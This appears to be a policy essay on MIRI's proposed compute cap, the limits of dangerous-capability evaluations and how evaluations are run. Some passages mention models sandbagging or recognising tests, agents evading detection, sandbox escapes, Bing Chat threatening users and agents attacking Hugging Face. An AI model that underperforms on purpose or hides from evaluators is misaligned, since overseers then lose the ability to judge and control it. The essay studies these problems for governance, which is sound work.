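The third method is to give a model more computing time when it answers a question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that rapid growth in this kind of computing would "derail" governance based on training thresholds. MIRI's fellowship programme supported a study of the problem, Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026). A cap on training can't stop an old model from becoming more useful, or more dangerous, when its users can afford to run it for longer.

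### The proposers' reply and its price

Scher and colleagues answer that governments would have to restrict research as well. Developers improve AI by using more computing and by finding better methods, and if governments limited only one, progress would continue through the other. The draft would therefore restrict research into much more efficient general-purpose training, more efficient AI chips, and ways to spread training across unmonitored sites. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

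The authors call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they see no other way to keep the limit effective. If the computing power needed for training kept falling at the historical rate, home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous, and the authors doubt that governments could or should monitor them.

This answers the objection in principle, but the rule is no longer as simple as comparing a count of operations with 10²⁴. Deciding whether a new training method would "materially advance toward" superintelligence takes expert judgement, and scientists will disagree. The historical rates also come from a period when researchers could work and publish freely. Nobody has measured how much a ban would slow them down, so nobody knows how long MIRI's margin would last.

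The authors think their plan would be sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they acknowledge that advances in AI could weaken it or make it fail, particularly a new approach that needed far less computing power.

### Exemptions and changes to the limits

Someone would still have to decide when to change the thresholds. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either country could veto the change.

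The consensus requirement is meant to protect the limits from pressure to relax them, but it also makes them hard to tighten. If methods improve and the threshold stays at 10²⁴, the limit becomes weaker in practice each year, and a country that wanted a looser limit could get one by refusing to agree to a lower number. The draft would work better if the thresholds fell automatically on a fixed schedule and consensus were needed to stop the fall.

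Exemptions raise a similar problem. The technical body could permit training above 10²⁴ for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, if its head judged the activity safe and neither country objected. But the head probably could not judge a large medical model safe without testing whether it had also acquired more general abilities.

The default when a regulator does not respond also matters. In a companion version of the treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on superintelligence, an application to train between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP is approved automatically if the agency does not respond within thirty days, though the agency can extend the deadline. Exemptions need a two-thirds vote of the council. MIRI's later rule has the same numerical limits but requires written consent from both countries' inspectors, so an overworked agency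 would let fewer runs through under it. Automatic approval puts part of the burden of proof back on the regulator, which must act in time to stop a run.

### Why the same institute wants evaluation research now

Article XIII of the MIRI draft would let the technical body require evaluations of models trained within the limits and use the results to decide whether to revise those limits. The body's staff would run the evaluations in its own facilities or in monitored data centres, and member states would not gain access to each other's models. The staff would also watch for advances in elicitation, since a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better.

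Scher and colleagues want governments to start preparing before any agreement exists. The immediate steps they list include funding research on evaluations, recruiting people who can assess threats from AI, and working with China on evaluation standards for biological and similar weapons. MIRI already had an interest in evaluations. Its staff page describes Barnett as working on the limitations of evaluations and their uses in regulation. A 2024 paper by Scher and Lisa Thiergart treated certifying model evaluations as one of three goals for verifying international agreements, according to 4o4 AI's *Summary*.

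This position is consistent. A computing limit lets governments decide whether a developer may train a model without testing it first, but they still need to know what models of a given size can do. The authors used such knowledge to set their limits, judging from the performance of existing models how much computing seemed safe. They would need it again for every exemption and revision, and to decide when to end the halt.

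The proposal therefore weakens the case for delaying limits until good tests exist much more than the case for building evaluation capacity. Governments could adopt a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP with the testers they have now. But even if training methods improved only at the slower estimated rate, governments would need reliable tests within a few years to know whether 10²⁴ was still low enough.

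## The case that evaluations give false assurance or delay rules

MIRI's researchers want both strict limits on training and more evaluations, but some other supporters of strict limits think evaluation work does harm. In *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI argues that organisations such as Apollo Research, METR and Britain's AI Security Institute should get no more money or attention for evaluation work. The adviser argues that tests cannot show that a model is safe, that testing draws effort away from legislation, and that the testers depend on the companies they test. A government could accept one of these objections without the others, and some are better reasons than others to build less evaluation capacity.

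### From a test result to a claim of safety

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart, who both worked at MIRI, examine how AI companies reason from test results to safety. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause serious harm, then choose a harmless "proxy task" to stand in for each dangerous task. If the model can't do the proxy tasks, the company infers that it can't do the dangerous ones and releases the model.

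Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. They can't let it try, so they ask it to correct mistakes in ordinary laboratory procedures, and it does badly. The company can call the model safe in this respect only if three things are true. The evaluators must have thought of every way the model could help. The ability they tested must be one the model would need in order to help. This may not hold here, because a model that is poor at laboratory procedures might still talk a skilled technician into doing the work. Finally, the evaluators must have got the model to perform as well as it can.

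The last assumption has failed in practice. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a set of cybersecurity tests on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one common type of software fault. Another team then gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, and it exploited 71% of the faults on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several.

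Companies also want to predict whether their next model will be dangerous, so they look for precursors, which are weaker abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. This adds seven more assumptions.

| What has to be true | Barnett and Thiergart's judgement in 2024 |
|---|---|
| **Finished models** | |
| Evaluators have considered every route to harm | Perhaps justifiable for misuse by people; much harder for a model acting on its own |
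| A model that fails the proxy task cannot do the dangerous task | Perhaps justifiable for misuse; unclear how to justify for a model acting on its own |
| Evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability | Perhaps justifiable for misuse, if evaluators have better access than attackers; unclear for a model acting on its own |
| **Future models** | |
| Evaluators have considered every route open to the next model | Not yet justifiable for misuse; not feasible for a model acting on its own |
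| The proxy tasks measure the precursors well | As for finished models |
| Evaluators have drawn out the precursors fully | As for finished models |
| Dangerous abilities cannot appear without the precursors | Not rigorously justifiable at present |
| The gap between precursor and danger is long enough to notice | Not robustly justifiable |
| Evaluators track everything that makes models more capable | Perhaps feasible, if developers must report honestly |
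| Forecasts from the tests are accurate | No track record exists |

Misuse is easier to evaluate than the risk of a model acting on its own, because evaluators only have to be better than attackers at getting the model to do harmful things. A company can give evaluators a model without safeguards and let them train it further, while the public gets only a monitored service. Evaluators lose that advantage if somebody steals the model or the company publishes it for download. To assess the risk of a model acting on its own, evaluators have to find everything it could do, and it may recognise the test or underperform on purpose.

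A developer that was 95% sure of each of the ten assumptions could be only about 60% sure that all ten held, if the assumptions were independent.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts. Development of a high-risk system would stop if tests revealed unacceptable danger or if the justifications were inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions, so a regulator who applied their rule strictly would come close to the halt that MIRI proposes. A regulator who wanted a milder rule would have to decide, without a test to settle the question, how much doubt to accept.

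### What later work has answered

Since 2024, researchers have made more progress on getting companies to declare their assumptions than on justifying those assumptions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities. Among other things, a company should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, how it elicited the model's abilities, which safeguards were active, and what would prove its conclusion wrong. The standard covers the quality of the report but not of the test, so a company could fully meet it with a poor test. Official guidance has moved in the same direction. The Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to explain why they developed a test and which contexts its results apply to.

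According to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually did not explain why their results, which often looked strong, indicated safety. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* gives the example of OpenAI's o3 model, which matched or substantially beat human experts on three of the four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting that OpenAI reported. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and it did not say what result would have changed its mind. In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared newer reports with the STREAM standard and still recommended more openness in some areas.

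The harder assumptions, about models acting on their own, remain largely unresolved. One response is METR's proposal, in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, to examine developers' internal incidents and ask whether AI agents inside a company could do serious harm undetected. A developer could then argue that it would notice a misbehaving model, instead of arguing that the model lacks dangerous abilities. That argument may hold even if evaluators fail to elicit some of the model's abilities. But it requires much deeper access to the company, and evaluators would still have to imagine how a model might avoid notice. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to make or check rigorous claims about loss of control.

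In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim replies to critics that even a bad evaluation gives some information, especially to people who understand what it measures. This is true of tests that a model passes by doing something dangerous, and Barnett and Thiergart say such a result can mark the latest point at which someone must act. The argument is less reassuring when the model does nothing dangerous, because a minister who hears that it "passed its safety tests" is unlikely to ask how well those tests stand in for the real risk. The British institute says it does not aim to designate any system as "safe".

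This objection counts against relying on evaluations alone, but hardly against building capacity, since Barnett and Thiergart want evaluations to continue and recommend giving outside auditors the same access as developers. It does limit what a government can expect for its money. More staff and better access would improve judgements about misuse, but would not, with present methods, let anyone certify that a very capable model is safe to run unsupervised.

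### Evidence before rules

Politicians may also cite poor measurement as a reason to postpone legislation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024 partly because he wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard of evidence makes evidence harder to get.

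Critics' main reason for doubting evaluations is that companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also hard to study in a laboratory, and a clean record is weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart shortly after launch in 1986.

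Casper and colleagues add that industries have used the same argument before. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison shows that companies can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that the demand is unreasonable for AI. By 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking killed people, whereas experts still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

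Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers wrote in 2024 that governments should require a high standard of evidence for risks before adopting "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues call the group's proposed milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, too vague to act on. They also point out that five of the seventeen had ties to AI businesses that the article did not disclose. A note was later added to the article that some authors had unlisted affiliations.

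In 2025 all seventeen, with three new co-authors, set out a fuller case and disclosed several business ties. They acknowledged that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had exploited uncertainty. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require large developers to disclose more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers who probe models in good faith. They also favoured agreeing in advance which evidence would lead to which policy, so that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on a response. Bommasani was also a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. California enacted a different frontier AI law, SB 53, a year after Newsom's veto, so the call for evidence did not block legislation there for long.

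The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, for example, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce information.

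They list fifteen process measures, beginning with government institutes that research risks and evaluate systems. The others include registration of models, reports of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers and independent risk assessments. They therefore want governments to build capacity and impose legal duties at the same time. In February 2025 they compared Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States, and found that none fully required the independent assessments.

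People still disagree about when to adopt substantive limits such as MIRI's cap on training. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* gives such a cap only modest support. Casper and colleagues defend computing thresholds as perhaps the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate models well, but mainly as a trigger for duties such as registration, where a mistake means some unnecessary paperwork for a company. A mistaken ban would be far more serious, so supporters of a cap have to rely on the argument about who should bear the burden of proof.

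The objection about delay therefore counts against making evaluation capacity a condition for passing any law. It counts against building that capacity only if doing so delays laws, as the ControlAI adviser believes. The adviser argues that evaluations make sense only under regulations that do not exist, and that they divert money from the campaign for such regulations. The adviser recommends funding ControlAI instead. Readers replied by listing laws, including the EU's AI Act, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and one thought that evaluators had helped to get them passed. Neither side supports its claim with measurements.

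### Whether a legal duty would create the testers

Requiring evaluation capacity before a law is passed delays the law, but a law could also come first and help build that capacity. Once a law requires outside assessments, companies have to buy them, so evaluation firms can hire and train people knowing they will have customers. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) notes that other fields developed their evaluation systems in response to crises, which suggests that rigorous testing often follows public pressure.

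A reader commenting on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* offers American drug regulation as an example. From 1962, manufacturers had to prove that a drug was both safe and effective, a requirement that followed public outcry over a disaster. The reader cites no source, but also offers a counterpoint, that the government could impose this duty because earlier laws had laid the groundwork. Another reader, who calls AI regulation a "chicken-egg problem", adds that legislators can create an agency with broad powers to work out the technical details later, but that this takes more political will.

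The record in AI so far gives mixed support to the reverse sequence, in which rules come before evaluation capacity. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, yet in January 2026 *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that specialised outside auditors of advanced AI were still few, new and all in the United States and Britain. Capacity had grown near the companies and donors rather than where the law was strictest. This is weak evidence, because the EU had not yet begun to enforce its duties on general-purpose models. The law did create some demand, since the AI Office has hired consultancies to develop test methods.

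If legislators start with a duty that only requires a company to hold an outside assessor's report, the company has an incentive to choose a lenient assessor. Legislators would then need someone to judge the assessors, and that person would need much of the same expertise.

### Money, models and former staff

The capture objection is that evaluators who depend on AI companies will end up serving them. There is good evidence of dependence. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examines 519 evaluations in 75 of the reports that companies publish with new models. The companies ran 68% of these evaluations themselves. The same few outside organisations appear repeatedly, and companies sometimes fund the evaluators who test their models.

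Public bodies take company money too, though not necessarily for testing. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced £5.6 million from OpenAI for the Alignment Project, a fund run by the AI Security Institute. The institute puts the fund's total at £27 million, so OpenAI's share is about a fifth. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic supplied computing, and that an OpenAI board member sits on the project's advisory board. The project pays for outside research on alignment, not for the institute's tests of models, but the institute now tests the products of companies that support one of its main programmes.

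METR refuses payment for its risk assessments, but it accepts model access and free use of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Its public list has fifteen evaluation reports up to September 2026, twelve of them done in partnership with developers. The other three had no company involvement. They covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone could download, so METR did not need the developers' permission. In an interview quoted by the ControlAI adviser, METR's chief executive said the early work was not "meaningful oversight", because confidentiality agreements left METR without formal authority to alert anyone to a problem.

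Staff also move between the companies and the evaluators. According to the adviser, METR's chief executive previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and the British institute's chief technology officer once led a team at OpenAI. Evaluators who have friends at the companies, and might later work there, may come to share the companies' view of which risks matter, even if nobody pressures them.

Capture would not always produce lenient results. Leicht observes in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that alarming findings can help a developer, because a model that schemes or breaks into computers also looks powerful. Companies can choose which findings to feature, and evaluators then look like part of the publicity.

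These cases show dependence, but none shows an evaluator softening a result. In August 2026 METR published an investigation, done in partnership with OpenAI, into how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack was already public by then, but an evaluator that depends on a company's cooperation can evidently still publish embarrassing material about it. Readers often can't judge for themselves whether dependence has affected a result. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access.

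The best reply to the objection is that people could hardly have acquired the expertise elsewhere, because until recently almost everyone who had trained or tested leading models had done so inside a few companies. A commenter on the ControlAI adviser's post compares them to economists who move between Wall Street and its regulators, and says that this arrangement has obvious faults but that a regulator whose staff had never worked in finance would have others. Skills learned with the companies' cooperation also reach public bodies, since METR gives technical help to the EU AI Office and works with the British institute.

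The reply explains why the field began this way. It defends the present funding less well, since a government can hire a former OpenAI employee without taking OpenAI's money. Several proposals would make evaluators less financially dependent on the companies they test. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) would have a separately governed fund collect the money and pay evaluators when they reach agreed milestones. The fund's managers would not see the findings, so they could not reward favourable ones. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* would let companies contribute alongside governments and donors, as long as no evaluator depended on a single funder and no company held a board seat. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) favours public money, with legal protection from the interests of the companies being tested.

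Evaluators have begun to set rules for themselves. They founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that outside evaluators have proposed minimum conditions covering access to models, payment that depends on results, and withdrawal from cases where they have a conflict of interest. Disclosure is another partial remedy, since it lets readers allow for a financial interest but does not remove it. In *Support us*, the research group Epoch AI promises to disclose any sponsorship or data agreement with industry and states that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares.

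The risk of capture is a reason not to rely on evaluations alone, and it also affects which capacity is worth building. A team that depends on companies to lend it models could lose access in the first serious dispute, when a regulator would need it most. Public money and a legal right of access would make the same team much more useful, even if half its members came from the companies.

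## How a standard evaluation is built, run and staffed

Public money for evaluation buys software, computing time, and people who can design tests and interpret the results. The software costs the least, because Britain's AI Security Institute gives away much of its own. It released its testing framework, Inspect, in May 2024 and now develops it with Meridian Labs, which Inspect's creator founded.

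### One evaluation, step by step

An evaluation in the Inspect framework combines a dataset of problems, a solver that answers each one, and a scorer that marks the answers. The UK AI Security Institute's guide to the framework, *Inspect*, includes an example that tests hacking ability with a game of "capture the flag", in which the player searches a computer for a hidden piece of text (the flag).

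Each entry in the dataset contains a description of the challenge, the files it needs and the correct flag. A simple quiz would have a question in place of the challenge and an answer in place of the flag.

The solver in this example is an agent. The model receives a short instruction to explore the system and find the flag, and two tools, one for running commands and one for running Python programs. It calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next step, repeating this until it submits an answer. Its commands run inside a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off to protect the tester's own machines, though containment has sometimes failed.

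The tester also sets limits. In the example, the model can submit up to three answers, and Inspect stops it after 30 messages. A model that needs 40 messages to find a flag will fail, and the tester may wrongly conclude that it lacks the ability.

The scorer marks a challenge as solved if the correct flag appears in the model's answer. This is quick and objective, but it does not check how the model found the flag. If someone accidentally left a file containing the solution in the sandbox, a model that opened the file would get the same mark as one that got through the computer's defences.

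Other questions can be answered correctly in many different wordings. Another of the guide's examples asks how to store passwords securely, and a model marks each reply by comparing it with a reference answer. By default, the model being tested marks its own replies, but the tester can choose a different marker. Self-marking may be good enough for a trial run, but a government that had to act on the result would want an independent marker and some human checks.

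### What a second institute can check

Inspect writes a log of every evaluation, which other institutes need to trust a result they did not produce. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.log*, the log records the model and its settings, the limits, the sandbox type, the dataset location, the software versions and an identifier for the exact version of the evaluation code. For each problem, it also records the exchange between the model and its tools, the final answer and the score.

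| What a second institute wants to do | Is the log enough? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recount the scores | Yes | Nothing |
| Mark the answers again | Yes | Its own scorer |
| Look for cheating | Yes | Staff to read the exchanges |
| Run the same test | No | The code, the dataset and the sandbox files |
| Test the same model | No | Access to the same version, set up in the same way |
| Get the same score | No | Repeated runs, and some tolerance for chance |

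The second institute can also check the log for changed scores. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* describes an editing function that keeps the old score and records who changed it and why. But the log is an ordinary file, so somebody could alter it without using that function. A rival state would probably want further proof, such as a digital fingerprint of the file, published by the testers on the day of the test.

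Running the test again is harder because the log mostly references the code and dataset rather than containing them. The code's identifier is useful only to someone with access to the first institute's code repository. If the tester changed the code without saving a new version, the identifier doesn't match the code that ran. The log records whether this happened.

The need to keep test questions secret makes evaluation logs even harder to share. A full log contains the questions and the correct answers, so sharing it reveals much of the test, and developers could then train their models on the questions. If an institute withholds the log to prevent this, others have to take its result on trust.

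Logs can also be a security risk. Inspect can resume an interrupted test from its log, but doing so runs code that the log names and uses the model connection recorded there. The institute tells users to resume tests only from logs they trust. Two rival governments could hardly trust each other's logs, so each would have to read the other's code before running it.

Even with the same code, the second institute might not be testing quite the same thing. In its best-practice document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that the same model may have materially different abilities depending on which company hosts it. For example, one company might store the model's numbers less precisely to save money, or let it read less text at once. A model's answers can also vary from run to run even when the tester has set its randomness to zero, partly because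 of how the host groups requests.

How much a score should vary between runs of the same test depends on the model. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who had tested 14 leading models reported that the same agent frequently produced different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. Suppose two agents each solve 50 of 100 challenges. One solves the same 50 every time, while the other has an even chance on every challenge. If both are retested, the first agent will score 50 again, but the other could easily score anywhere from 40 to 60. If one institute reports a score of 50 and another gets 42, the second institute can't tell whether the first made a mistake unless someone has run the test several times. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times.

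They also found that agents became much more accurate between early 2024 and late 2025 but only slightly more reliable. They call their findings preliminary because they used a limited set of benchmarks. If the pattern holds, results will still be hard to repeat even with stronger models.

### Who uses Inspect

Other evaluators have adopted Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework. The institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo Research gave up its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, which had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". METR has built a platform on top of Inspect to run larger and more complex evaluations. Other government institutions also use Inspect, and more than 240 people have contributed to its code. This is the institute's account of its own product, but Apollo Research is unlikely to have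 replaced a working tool without a good reason.

A government that starts an evaluation team today can therefore skip some of the slow work that is given as a reason to build early. It can also choose from over 200 ready-made evaluations. But a fault in Inspect could affect several institutes at once, and their results would then agree but all be wrong. Anyone can read the code, which improves the chance that somebody will notice the fault.

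A team needs more than a test framework. The Engineering Playbook, which the institute released in June 2026, describes the institute's system in five layers. "Evaluate" is the test framework. "Isolate" covers ways to run tests safely, with stronger containment for riskier work. "Connect" is a gateway between researchers and the companies whose models they call, which lets the institute audit the calls and control their cost. "Run" gives each researcher a machine, data and computing power. "Scale" lets the institute host the largest models that anyone can download, which takes supercomputer-scale computing.

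The institute spent two years building all this and suggests that other organisations could use the five layers as a pattern for "building their own AISI". They would get the designs and any code the institute has released. They would still need computing power, a secure building, staff and companies willing to share unreleased models.

### One model, two scores

Two institutes with identical software can still make different choices, and a single choice can decide the result. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from ARC Prize, is a clear example. Its simple turn-based games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score measures how efficiently the player solves the games compared with people, who can solve all of them.

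In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, which are programs that connect a model to a test by passing it information and carrying out its moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and to condense a long history instead of cutting off the oldest part. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and the cost of each run at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

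| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

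The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 34 points higher than at maximum effort on the Standard harness. The higher scores also cost less to obtain.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained why this might happen, using tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own later results for Astra fit the explanation.

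Each harness suits a different purpose. ARC Prize wants to compare companies on equal terms, and it believes a truly general AI should cope with the plain harness. OpenAI wants tests to match how customers use its models. The higher score matters more to a regulator concerned about the worst a model could do, because a criminal would use whichever setup worked best.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, between Astra's 99.9% and an earlier model's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Astra still did far better than the earlier model on the same harness, but the press had greatly exaggerated the gap.

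A law could have the same problem if it imposed strict duties on any model that scored above 80% on some test. Those duties would apply to Astra with one harness but not the other, and its developer would have an incentive to argue for the harness that gave the lower score. The law would have to specify the harness, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts and the budget, or name an official to decide them.

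The Provider Adapter uses the company's own features and preserves private reasoning that ARC Prize can't see. ARC Prize therefore gets a higher score but learns less about how the model achieved it. For this reason, a regulator might want both results, which ARC Prize now intends to publish for other models.

### The steps that governments have agreed

Governments have started writing guidance on these choices. In January 2026 the American standards body NIST released a draft, AI 800-2, and asked for comments by the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary. The draft covers three stages: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The international network's document builds on the first two stages and adds advice for outside evaluators,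 particularly on elicitation.

The network tells testers to start by writing down why they are doing the evaluation. Someone comparing two products may care about average performance, while someone assessing a risk may care about the worst case. Testers should then define the ability they want to measure and state what they have left out. For example, "mathematical reasoning" is too vague to measure directly, so they have to specify which kinds of problem will represent it.

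They can then look for existing benchmarks that fit. The network advises them to read some of the questions themselves, check that the benchmark is neither too easy nor too hard, and consider whether the model may have seen the questions during training, which would inflate its score. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported that NIST has started a testing programme that keeps its data away from models before they are tested, initially for models that handle images as well as text.

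The next step is the protocol, the full set of procedures for the test. The network says testers should mark every model's answers by the same criteria. But if they want to know what each model can do at its best, they may vary the prompts and settings, since a prompt that suits one model may confuse another. On this advice, a tester measuring Astra's full ability could use the Provider Adapter harness, while a tester ranking Astra against its competitors would have good reason to use the standard one.

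The next step is elicitation. The network describes one of the most common and damaging mistakes here, which is to improve the prompts on the same questions that produce the final score. Suppose a tester tries 20 equally good prompts on 50 questions, and the model gets half the questions right on average with each prompt. Some prompts will score higher by luck. If the scores vary independently, the best prompt will score about 63%, and a tester who reports that figure will overstate the model's ability by about 13 percentage points.

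The remedy is to divide the questions into three separate groups. Testers explore with perhaps two to five questions, use 70–80% to improve the prompts and settings, and keep the remaining 20–30% unseen until the final score. With a benchmark of 200 questions, that might mean 5 for exploring, 145 for improving and 50 for the final score. A model that scores 50% on those last 50 questions could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 36% to 64%, so a regulator who needed a precise figure would need a much larger benchmark. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of questions in each group usually matters more.

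The network wants testers to try a small part of the evaluation first, record every setting and keep the full logs. They should then read a selection of the exchanges, because a model may score low by misreading the instructions or refusing to answer, or high by looking up the answers online. Testers should also watch for remarks that show the model has recognised that it is being tested, though it may recognise this without saying so. If their scores differ substantially from the developer's, they should find out why, since the service hosting the model may be running a degraded version.

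### What the guidance leaves out

The network's document covers only automated tests, where software marks the answers, and mostly tests of ability. It assumes testers will use existing evaluations and does not explain how to build new ones. It also leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of tendencies, tests of agents and assessments that need an expert to judge the work. For tests of agents, it refers readers to NIST's draft and other guides, and it notes many of its practices still apply. The capture-the-flag test and ARC-AGI-3 are outside its scope because both require a model to act over many steps.

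Another omission is the human uplift study, which measures whether people do a task better with a model's help than with an alternative such as an internet search. These studies take much longer than automated tests because researchers have to recruit and supervise people. They also come closer to answering a government's questions about misuse, because a high score on biology questions shows that a model has knowledge, but not that a novice could use that knowledge to make anything.

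The document also doesn't cover how to interpret results, and this omission matters most for regulation. A tester who follows every step may be able to report confidently that a model solves 62% of the problems, but the document has no guidance on whether 62% is dangerous. Ten governments could therefore agree on a measurement and still disagree about whether to act on it.

NIST's draft goes further by covering agents and adding a third stage on analysis and reporting. Judging by the Princeton comment, NIST asks evaluators in that stage to state how uncertain their results are, share details and data, and qualify their claims. It also encourages them to release transcripts of what the model did. In a separate report, AI 800-3, NIST used results from 22 models on three benchmarks to show that a fuller statistical method often gives a more precise estimate of the uncertainty. These practices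 help readers judge how far to trust a score, but whoever writes the rule still has to decide which scores indicate danger.

The Princeton researchers support the draft but object that it treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and certainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement and reports to cover the worst failures as well as the average. An agent that deletes a company's database once in a hundred tasks may be less acceptable than one that puts a date in the wrong format ten times.

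NIST published another draft in August 2026, on assessing the effects of AI in particular uses. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) starts by observing that requirements and methods vary widely between fields. Having more guidance is progress, but governments have agreed most fully on the kind of test that is easiest to automate. An agreement between states about autonomous hacking or biological weapons would depend mainly on tests that are harder to automate.

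### What the work costs

Good practice takes a lot of labour and computing. Suppose a team runs 100 capture-the-flag challenges five times each, and a specialist needs 15 minutes to read one attempt. Reading all 500 attempts would take 125 hours, or more than three working weeks, for one model with one harness. The network suggests using AI to scan the attempts for signs of cheating, but says people should check a representative sample of the scanner's work.

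ARC Prize's comparison of harnesses took twelve runs of one model on one benchmark, and the computing cost about $359,000 in total. The same exercise would use about 3.6% of the American centre's $10 million a year, and running everything five times would use about 18%. Few tests are as expensive as ARC-AGI-3, though, and developers often let evaluators use their models free of charge.

Governments have provided very different resources for this work. The British institute has over 100 technical staff and about eight times the American centre's budget, while the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. The chairs of the EU's code of practice have called for 100 staff in the AI safety unit. Headcounts are a rough guide to evaluation capacity, since the British institute also does research on alignment.

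### Making evaluation a profession

More posts won't help if qualified people keep choosing better-paid jobs in private companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, wants the European Commission to help create a profession of evaluators. In April 2026, its head of European policy proposed training programmes, dedicated funding for independent evaluation organisations, regular meetings where evaluators share their methods, and a public register of evaluators who have worked with the AI Office (Uuk, 2026, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*).

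Evaluators would need experience testing general-purpose models and attacking them to find weaknesses, as well as a record of independent assessment. Uuk accepts that this experience could come from universities, campaign groups or evaluation organisations, and regards technical experience at an AI company as an asset.

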